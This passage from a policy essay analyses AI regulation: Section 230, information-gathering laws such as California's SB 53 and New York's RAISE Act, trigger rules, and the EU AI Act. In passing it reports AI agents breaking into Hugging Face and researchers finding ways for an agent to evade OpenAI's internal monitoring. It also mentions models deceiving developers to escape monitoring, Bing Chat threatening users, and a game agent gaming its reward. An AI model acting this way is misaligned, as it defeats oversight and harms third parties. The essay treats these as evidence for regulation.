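
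The administration's own review, introduced by Vice President Al Gore, later called private leadership and a minimal government role "both durable and sufficiently flexible" (White House). Winter and Bullock also think the hands-off approach has aged better than the Audio Home Recording Act, and they contrast the American technology industry with Europe's much weaker one. They describe the writer Adam Thierer's proposal to extend "permissionless innovation" to AI, under which government would mostly enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

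The comparison with Europe is weaker evidence for regulatory restraint than it seems, because American companies also had a large single market and far more venture capital. The EU's strict privacy regulation applied only from 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were already very large. Europe also protected platforms. Under a 2000 directive, a website that hosted illegal material was not liable if it removed the material once it knew about it. This suggests that Section 230's unconditional protection was not essential to a working internet, though it may well have helped American firms grow faster.

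The better evidence for restraint comes from the rules Congress attempted. Its 1996 indecency ban would have threatened ordinary website owners with prison for material that adults had a right to read. The legislators who wrote it would probably not have written a good law on social media feeds, which did not exist yet.

Critics of Section 230 focus on what victims lost. Senator Lindsey Graham's office (2025) describes cases in which criminals blackmailed children with sexual images, and some of the children killed themselves within hours. It says the families cannot sue the platforms the criminals used. The criminals are liable whatever happens to Section 230, so the dispute is about whether a company that could have prevented the harm should be liable too.

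Defenders reply that the cost of lawsuits would silence lawful speech. In Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick argues that the clause works by getting weak cases dismissed early, and that without this a website would delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit, even one it would eventually win. This seems right for a small forum that cannot afford a year of legal fees, but less so for Meta, which can.

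Copyright can help test the disagreement because, since 1998, the same companies have had conditional protection from copyright claims and unconditional protection from most other claims. Sites full of users' videos and photographs still grew under the conditional protection. But it gives companies a reason to remove lawful material whenever someone complains, which is the danger Masnick describes. To give victims a remedy, Congress would have had to accept some removal of lawful material.

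Regulating late has been difficult but not impossible. Since 2022, thousands of lawsuits over social media's effects on young people have gathered in one federal court. The trial judge found that Section 230 significantly limited the claims and barred some complaints about design features because those features concerned publishing other people's posts. In March 2026, however, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable under consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). General law could still address some of the harm, as supporters of waiting say it can with AI, but it took decades.

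### Section 230 in 2026

Ten U.S. senators, five from each party, sponsored the *Sunset Section 230 Act* in December 2025. It would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law so that victims could sue, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office. In July 2026, a tracker kept by the Free Speech Coalition, which opposes the bill, showed no action on it since its introduction (*Sunset Section 230 Act*). Representative Harriet Hageman's rival House bill, the *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), would end Section 230 after December 31, 2026. Neither bill had become law by early December.

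The sponsors dislike Section 230 for partly opposite reasons. Durbin thinks platforms remove too little harmful material, while Hageman complains of "years of censorship". The Washington Times (2026) reported warnings that a change might push platforms either to censor heavily or to stop moderating. Opponents of the law could agree to repeal it but disagree about every replacement, and meanwhile it stays in force.

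Narrower measures have moved further. In June the House passed a children's online safety package by 267 to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals covering addictive design and AI chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

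The most promising change in mid-November was an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. It would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Victims might still not get to court, because users of some platforms, such as the gaming platform Roblox, agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration. Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley have introduced a second bill to stop companies from using such agreements when a minor is harmed online, so late reformers have to change companies' contracts as well as the statute.

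Courts have narrowed Section 230's protection faster than Congress has. On August 10 the Ninth Circuit held that the law provides a defence to liability but not a right to avoid a lawsuit, so Meta and TikTok could not appeal immediately when a trial judge let claims against them proceed. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the judges did not decide how far Section 230 covers those claims.

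When Congress combined the House and Senate bills, it added a sentence barring claims under inconsistent state laws. The judges relied partly on this sentence, because they thought such a minor change was unlikely to create an immunity from suit. The legal historian Jeff Kosseff, quoted by Masnick and Beadon, says the drafters added it precisely to stop lawsuits. Thirty years later, this disagreement affects thousands of cases.

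Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that the decision will make it harder for services of every size to end lawsuits early. A trial judge can still dismiss a claim at the start, so Masnick overstates the effect in saying that the Ninth Circuit judges removed the part of the law that mattered. But a small website that loses at that stage will have to pay for the rest of the case before it can appeal.

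### Abstaining as a first framing

The Clinton administration described its policy as leaving the internet alone, but Congress had already changed the law in the industry's favour with Section 230. Meta accepted in the Ninth Circuit case that without Section 230 it would face the same rules as publishers in print, television and radio. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws. Congress had framed a website as a place where other people speak, which made sense for a message board. Courts now have to decide whether arranging a feed by algorithm to hold a teenager's attention is also just publishing other people's speech.

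Courts may well decide that Section 230 does not protect AI chatbots, because the law does not shield a service from liability for content the service itself creates, and a chatbot generates its own answers. A legislature that wanted to shield AI developers would then have to do so explicitly.

The internet case supports delaying detailed rules much better than it supports granting immunity during the delay. Officials who monitored electronic payments without regulating them kept the power to do so later, while Section 230 gave companies a legal right that they could defend in court and in Congress. The same distinction applies to an AI law that postpones federal licensing but blocks state laws or lawsuits in the meantime. Legislators may focus on the licensing provisions, as many focused on indecency in 1996, but the blocking clause may last longer.

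*Congresswoman Hageman Introduces Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* argues that Congress should always attach an expiry date when it grants such broad protection. An expiry date does not guarantee that a protection will end. Congress repeatedly extended the three-year tax ban of 1998 and made it permanent in 2016, because by then companies and customers were used to it. An expiry date would still have helped the critics of Section 230, since its defenders would have needed to win a vote to keep it. The three-year preemption in the Trahan–Obernolte draft on AI has that advantage, but three years is long enough for companies to build their business around the absence of state rules and then ask Congress for an extension.

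## Building information powers and expertise before substantive rules

In 1997 the Clinton administration promised to reconsider self-regulation on privacy if it failed, but never said how to measure failure. Several proposals for AI would use the first laws to gather evidence of whether self-regulation is failing. Companies would disclose what they know about their models' dangers, and governments would hire people able to judge the disclosures. Most limits on the models themselves would come later.

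### Radical optionality

The fullest version is *Radical Optionality*, the April 2026 essay by Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. It starts from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody can say with confidence what such AI will be able to do, whom it will help or harm, or how best to govern it.
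- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

The second assumption implies that detailed rules written now would probably fail to achieve their aims. The third and fourth imply that doing nothing is also a mistake. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now and invest heavily in the information, staff and legal powers they would need to act well later.

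Sceptics will dispute the first assumption, but much of the programme would still be justified without it, because the programme overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policies. That assumption mainly affects how much to spend. The order of work depends more on the fourth assumption, which is supported by the FAA's slow progress towards a spaceflight rule.

Winter and Bullock begin with two kinds of disclosure. A transparency requirement makes a company publish information, such as its safety framework, so that academics and campaigners can examine it. A reporting requirement sends information to the government, which can see trade secrets and security details that would be dangerous to publish. Winter and Bullock think American states mostly lack the means to handle confidential reports securely, so they would leave reporting requirements to the federal government. The Biden administration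 proposed a federal reporting rule covering internal safety tests and the protection of models from theft, but the government abandoned it after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Audits would come next, to judge whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would require large developers to be assessed every six months by private organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. An Ohio bill would make such licences voluntary. Many of these bills note that there are no settled standards for assessing AI systems or for assessing the assessors. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that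 two researchers had found several ways for an agent to evade the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents. Such findings are a good reason to check what companies disclose.

Whistleblower protection gives officials a source of information that the company does not control. Winter and Bullock support a Senate bill that would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law. That matters because dangerous conduct in a new field may be legal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

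The other measures concern the government itself. Agencies would share information with one another and with allies, as Britain and the United States do when they test models together before release. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money. Britain's equivalent receives about ten times as much as CAISI does. Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure, and suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also oppose overriding state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them.

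### Evidence as the first aim of a law

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar programme by considering how much evidence should be required before regulating AI. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that scientific ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process rules reduce that ignorance.

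They also doubt that waiting would produce balanced evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Some harms are harder to measure than others, so researchers know less about them. A good record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

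Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for evidence-seeking laws.

| Type of goal | What the law would provide |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute to study and test AI |
| Records that developers must make | Registration of models; basic facts and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
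| Ways to use the records | Redacted copies for the public and full copies for officials; power for courts to compare a developer's records with those of its peers |
| Other sources of evidence | Labels on AI-generated content; whistleblower protection; incident reporting |

By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one, its testing institute.

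The power for courts to compare developers' records of their products' dangers deserves more attention. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. A company that follows this advice learns less about its own products. If every developer had to keep such records and a judge could compare them, the legal risk would come from carelessness rather than from writing dangers down. Some companies would probably respond with bland documents that admit nothing, so officials would still need the skill to notice what was missing.

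The warning about delay comes from the history of regulating tobacco and fossil fuels. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess the subject of each. In one, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third comes from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. The resemblance doesn't establish the third group's motives or the size of AI's risks, but it does suggest a way to test whether calls for more evidence are sincere, since someone who wants more evidence has little reason to oppose an inexpensive rule that would produce it.

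California roughly followed this path. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and asked for science-based rules. He then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law based on their principle of "trust but verify".

### What the laws collect

The narrower law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the duties in its analysis of the final bill:

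1. A large developer publishes a safety framework. It explains how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does then, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The company reviews the framework every year and publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.
2. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results.
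3. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models.
4. Any frontier developer, large or not, reports a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Under the law, a large developer must follow the framework it wrote and must not make materially false statements about it, but the law sets no safety standard of its own. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

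The definition of an incident determines most of what officials will hear about. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only category that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

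New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature make it more specific, and the amendments brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws use the same computation and revenue thresholds, but New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). More importantly, a new office in New York's financial regulator can write rules under the Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), while California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

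The EU collects more detail but publishes less of it. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the AI Act. If developers of the most advanced models sign it, they must write a safety framework, give each update to the European AI Office, and report serious incidents. They must also write a report on how each model complies with the framework, though Winter and Bullock note that they do not always have to send these documents to the regulator.

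### What the laws had yielded by December 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge how such laws would affect companies' practices or the risks. Ten months later, the published frameworks are the easiest part to examine. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Zhu checked whether the company's own account of each revision disclosed each material change.

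For 64% of the changes to company commitments that Zhu traced, the company's account did not identify both the change and its direction. The share falls to 30% if a vague mention of the commitment, or of its type, is enough. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

These figures need some care because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the documents independently. Some of the revisions also predate SB 53, and a company can have good reasons to drop a commitment. The finding still exposes a gap in the law, which requires a company to justify a modified framework but not to list what changed. Zhu recommends requiring that list. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies when it revises its main safety policy, so the extra work seems manageable.

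Incident reporting has had a worse start. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because nobody was killed or injured, and late amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it.

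State officials then turned to other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and that it made deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain far more information than an incident form, but officials must first know that something happened.

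Most of the remaining evidence is confidential or not yet available. California's emergency office accepts incident reports from the public and developers, and the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. The office must give the legislature an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. New York opened registration for large developers on November 10, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Governor Hochul announced the new oversight office's first full-time hire only in September, nine months after she signed the law (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

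So far, the laws have produced more documents than knowledge. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step, but they want California to strengthen independent testing and make sure that officials hear enough about serious incidents.

### Trigger rules and who decides

Legislatures can connect this information to action through trigger rules, which they write in advance and which take effect only when a stated condition is met. Winter and Bullock suggest such rules as one way to keep regulation flexible, because rigid rules adopted early are more likely to miss their target or become obsolete. A usable trigger rule has to specify how to measure the condition, who judges the result, what happens next and how the restriction ends.

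OpenAI applied a rule of this kind to itself in August 2026. It said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The pause shows that a trigger can interrupt valuable work even when the company decides for itself whether the trigger has been met. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold and could rewrite it. SB 53 leaves these decisions to developers too, since it only requires them to describe their thresholds and what they do when a model crosses one.

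A hypothetical example shows why it matters who judges a model's test results. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, so about 70% of the alarms will be false. A developer that calls its own result a false alarm will usually be right, but it will have a strong financial reason to say so even when it is wrong.

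If the flagged models took a second, independent test with the same error rates, it would flag about 3 dangerous models and 1 safe one. Most alarms would then be real, but the two tests together would miss nearly 2 of the 5 dangerous models instead of 1. One compromise is to delay release briefly after the first alarm and impose the heavier restriction only after a second.

Everyone who could judge whether a trigger has been met has a weakness. Developers know their models best but have the most to lose from a restriction. Licensed private assessors would be more independent, though less so if developers chose and paid them. An agency has legal authority but may lack the skill to run the test. A legislature that kept the decision for itself would need a new vote, which a trigger rule is meant to avoid. It seems better to have outside assessors report the measurement and an agency decide by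 a deadline. If the agency missed the deadline, the restriction would start automatically, so that an understaffed agency could not cancel the rule by failing to act.

### Do these measures cost little?

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would impose only negligible burdens on companies. Their best example is the abandoned federal reporting rule, which they say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Running the tests described in the email costs more than sending it, but the leading developers already ran such tests, and Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to risk assessments. For those companies, the extra cost is mostly paperwork. Dean Ball warns about compliance documents that need updating almost every month, and this paperwork would burden a small company more than a large one.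 California and New York partly address this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Other measures place a heavy burden on developers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's own new safeguards took "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power and caused great cost and delay to its research. A requirement to monitor training runs is a process rule under the definition that Casper and colleagues use, and it also produces excellent evidence. So a rule in this supposedly light category can still be burdensome. The burden of the six-monthly assessments in the FRONTIER AI Act probably falls between those of the lightest and heaviest measures.

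Information powers also burden governments, mainly by taking up the time of scarce experts. They create a security risk too, because confidential reports on how models fail would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange the reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would save each state from building its own system, but it would give thieves a single place to attack.

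Published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection cost little, so they can be justified without arguing that the stakes warrant almost any expense. Continuous monitoring and frequent audits are more expensive and need some argument that the risk is large.

### Objections to starting with information

Critics say that information laws suit the companies they cover. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. According to the Assembly committee, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the $10 million maximum penalty and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Those protections now cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, a narrowing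 described in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025). An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and now wants to strengthen it, which fits the suspicion that such rules favor incumbents. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, says smaller competitors may be unable to absorb costs that OpenAI can. But a rule can help both an incumbent and the public, and monitoring would have been useful in July. Winter and Bullock add that sweeping alternatives, such as a treaty against frontier AI, have no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want stricter rules should support more modest ones in the meantime. Their argument answers those who would reject the law as too weak, but it does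 not justify the amendments, because audits and contractor protections are themselves information measures.

A second objection is that information laws can replace binding ones. Legislators may feel they have dealt with AI, and companies can point to the existing law when anyone proposes another. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, now says that Newsom should have approved the first one, according to Pho. The chemical case lends some support to this objection, because EPA's voluntary programme produced data on substances that the agency had almost no practical power to restrict. Casper and colleagues answer the opposite fear, of a slippery slope to overregulation, by saying that stricter rules will follow only if the evidence persuades policymakers. That is reassuring to companies, but it also means that an information law does not guarantee stricter rules, even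 when they are needed.

Disclosures may also go unread. One full-time official cannot follow the changing promises of every large developer, let alone examine the tests behind them. Publication helps because outsiders can do some of the reading, as Zhu did, and AI has made that kind of comparison much easier. But nobody outside government can read confidential incident reports. A legislature that wants officials to use these reports should fund staff to read them in the same law that requires them, and could require the agency to publish what it did in response.

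Political will may fade before the evidence arrives. Trigger rules are the best answer to this problem, because the legislature passes them while it is still paying attention and they take effect later without a new majority. A later legislature can still repeal a rule before it takes effect, and companies will have a strong reason to lobby for that as the trigger approaches. But they would have to win a vote to do so, which is harder than blocking new legislation under an ordinary information law.

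The hardest objection to answer is that an option is useless to a government that doesn't recognise when to use it. A reader made this point in a comment on Bullock's short version of the essay, and one of Winter and Bullock's own examples supports it. They note that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, repeatedly predicting that it would level off. The agency had expert staff and good data throughout, so hiring experts and collecting reports would not guarantee that an AI agency saw a rapid change coming.

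Officials may also see the danger but be unable to say so. Another commenter on Bullock's article wrote that the president has been able to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, which makes it harder to build an independent expert staff. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by Congress and the White House to keep agencies from misusing their powers, but that does little to help if the White House doesn't want to hear a warning.

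A trigger rule reduces both problems because it fixes the meaning of a test result before anyone knows whom the result will embarrass. It works only for dangers already described well enough to test. Winter and Bullock's second assumption is that nobody can yet describe most dangers, so officials will still have to judge some as they appear.

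## How a first law fixes the definition of the problem

A law that only collects information must still define which models, companies and incidents it covers, even if the legislature cannot yet describe most of AI's dangers. Those definitions are the core of the law's framing, its account of what the problem is, whom it concerns and which agency should deal with it. Early framings are prone to lock-in, the tendency of an early legal choice to persist because it has become hard to change.

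### How a definition takes hold

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. Trump revoked the order before the department finished, but California legislators had already used the same figure in SB 1047, and it is now in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Drafters probably found a number that others had used easier to defend than a new one.

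In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson explains why such choices stick. In a process with increasing returns, each step in one direction makes the next more attractive and a change of course harder. The economic historian Douglass North had applied this idea to institutions. New rules take a lot of money and effort to set up, and people learn to work within them and plan on them lasting. North observed that if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

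With AI, the process starts with what the law covers. SB 53 defined an incident so narrowly that it left out the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, had a broader definition. According to the text archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it would have counted a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The break-in might have qualified, though OpenAI could have disputed that it raised this risk.

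Next, an agency receives the mandate and hires people to carry it out. Pierson cites research suggesting that people in complex situations filter out information that contradicts their existing "mental maps". Mistaken maps are slow to change in politics because it has no clear measure of success like profit. Officials who have spent their careers certifying medical devices will therefore tend to see an AI agent as a kind of device. Lawmakers sometimes deliberately make an agency hard to redirect because their rivals may soon control it.

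Companies then build compliance departments around the law. Pierson objects to calling this spending a sunk cost, because the company keeps benefiting from it as long as the rules stay the same. A company may therefore defend a law it once opposed. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and now wants California to add to it.

Courts have to fit new cases into old terms, as they do with Section 230 and social media feeds. In 1998 Congress banned tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and one of the ban's drafters said it targeted "black boxes", or physical decoding devices. Pirates used free software instead. Courts applied the ban to the software and even to web links leading to it, which raised free speech questions that Congress had not expected.

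By that time, legislators have usually turned to other subjects. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to work on Social Security's long-term finances because he saw a shortfall in 2010 as "some other guy's problem". Current politicians bear the burden of replacing a law, while their successors get most of the benefits. Congress has amended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act several times since 1984, but its central ban on accessing a computer "without authorization" still uses wording from 1996. Read literally, the ban made it a crime to use social media at work, and prosecutors charged several defendants on such readings before courts narrowed the law.

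Pierson describes how early choices lead to "bounded change", in which people keep revising an arrangement but rarely abandon it. Governments can still force a switch when switching is easy, as Britain did with the metric system. How hard an AI law is to replace should therefore depend on how much people have built around it.

### Terms that stop matching their purpose

Lock-in does the most harm when the definition is bad. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock examine misspecification, a mismatch between what a rule measures or targets and the harm it was meant to prevent. They borrow the term from AI research. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. It learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats.

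Most rules rely on a stand-in for the harm they are meant to prevent. If a park bans "vehicles" to keep out diesel fumes, the ban is overinclusive because it also covers electric cars. If the purpose is quiet, the ban is underinclusive because it still allows loudspeakers. Some mismatch is worth accepting because drivers and police find a speed limit of 55 much easier to apply than an instruction to drive safely.

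Changes in technology can turn a tolerable mismatch between a law's definition and the problem into a serious one. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. The government raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million in 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By the late 1990s buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work, but the government kept that type of limit until 2006.

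Nevada corrected its mistake much faster. Its 2011 law on driverless cars accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature repealed and replaced it. Nevada may have acted faster because companies that a law covers by mistake can lobby for a correction, while companies it misses have no reason to complain. Congress never extended the 1992 home-taping law to computers, for example. An AI law that covers too little is therefore probably harder to fix than one that covers too much, unless an agency has both the power and a strong motive to fix it.

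### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law, like the EU's rules for lifts and medical devices. Under such laws, the maker states what a product is for, checks it against technical standards before selling it, and in some cases pays an outside body to confirm the result. The proposal therefore sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most others alone.

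ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still working on the Act. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the negotiators added separate duties for these models, and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, agree that general-purpose AI needs some separate policies.

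The added duties still apply to each model a company sells, not to the company. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. This works for a toaster, which is harmless until somebody uses it. It works badly for AI agents, which can do harm during testing, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did. A regulator might argue that the duties on a model already on sale also cover later tests of it, but a law that regulated companies would not need that argument.

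Some parts of the Act are much easier to change than others.

| Part of the Act | How it can change |
|---|---|
| Computation threshold and other criteria for systemic risk | The Commission acts, and Parliament or the governments can block it within three months |
| High-risk uses within the areas already listed, such as employment and education | The same |
| The list of areas, the banned practices and the starting dates | New legislation |
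| Regulation by product and model instead of by company | New legislation, and probably a rewrite |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, made the first large set of changes. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for stand-alone systems, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Product-safety law depends on both, so the delay resulted partly from the original framing.

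The delay also enlarges an exemption. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling it without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. American law exempted existing chemicals in a similar way, though with no such limit on redesign.

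Other amendments kept the product framing but broadened it. AI agents appear in a new list of codes for certification bodies, but only as an example of "other emerging AI technologies". A new ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent starts on December 2, 2026. It applies if the maker intends that result, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has no adequate safeguards. The EU's AI Office now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both, which is a step towards overseeing companies.

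National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses against treating the changes as a broad pause. The EU moved its deadlines and strengthened enforcement, but within its 2021 framework, much as Pierson would predict.

### California's $100 million line

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* presented the cost threshold as a way to spare the vast majority of start-ups.

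Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones, and said its training run cost about $5.6 million. Critics of the bill say this made its $100 million threshold obsolete.

DeepSeek's reported training cost was about an eighteenth of SB 1047's threshold, and the two figures are close to comparable. A common objection is that DeepSeek's figure leaves out most of what the company spent. The figure is 2.788 million hours of chip use multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and it does exclude earlier research and experiments. But SB 1047's measure was almost as narrow, because it counted the computing that trained the model, at average cloud prices, and not salaries or the purchase price of chips.

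The bill's wording left some doubt about whether failed runs and experiments counted. Even if they had used ten times as much computing as the final run and California had counted them all, the total would have been about $61 million, still below the bill's threshold. It is misleading to compare the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's final run with an American company's whole budget.

The critics are less convincing when they blame the cost threshold alone. V3 was trained on Nvidia's H800 chips, each of which can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At that speed, its 2.788 million chip-hours of training would total about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the bill's compute threshold. The bill would therefore have missed V3 even without a cost threshold. It would also have missed R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, because the bill covered further training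 only when the starting model was covered.

DeepSeek is therefore better evidence against relying on the size of a training run at all. Winter and Bullock cite an earlier example, in which the cost of training a simple image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, cheaper chips explain only a fourfold fall, and the remaining fiftyfold presumably came from better methods. The cost of training large language models may not fall as fast, but models below any fixed threshold will become more capable each year. The EU's law is somewhat better suited to this because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

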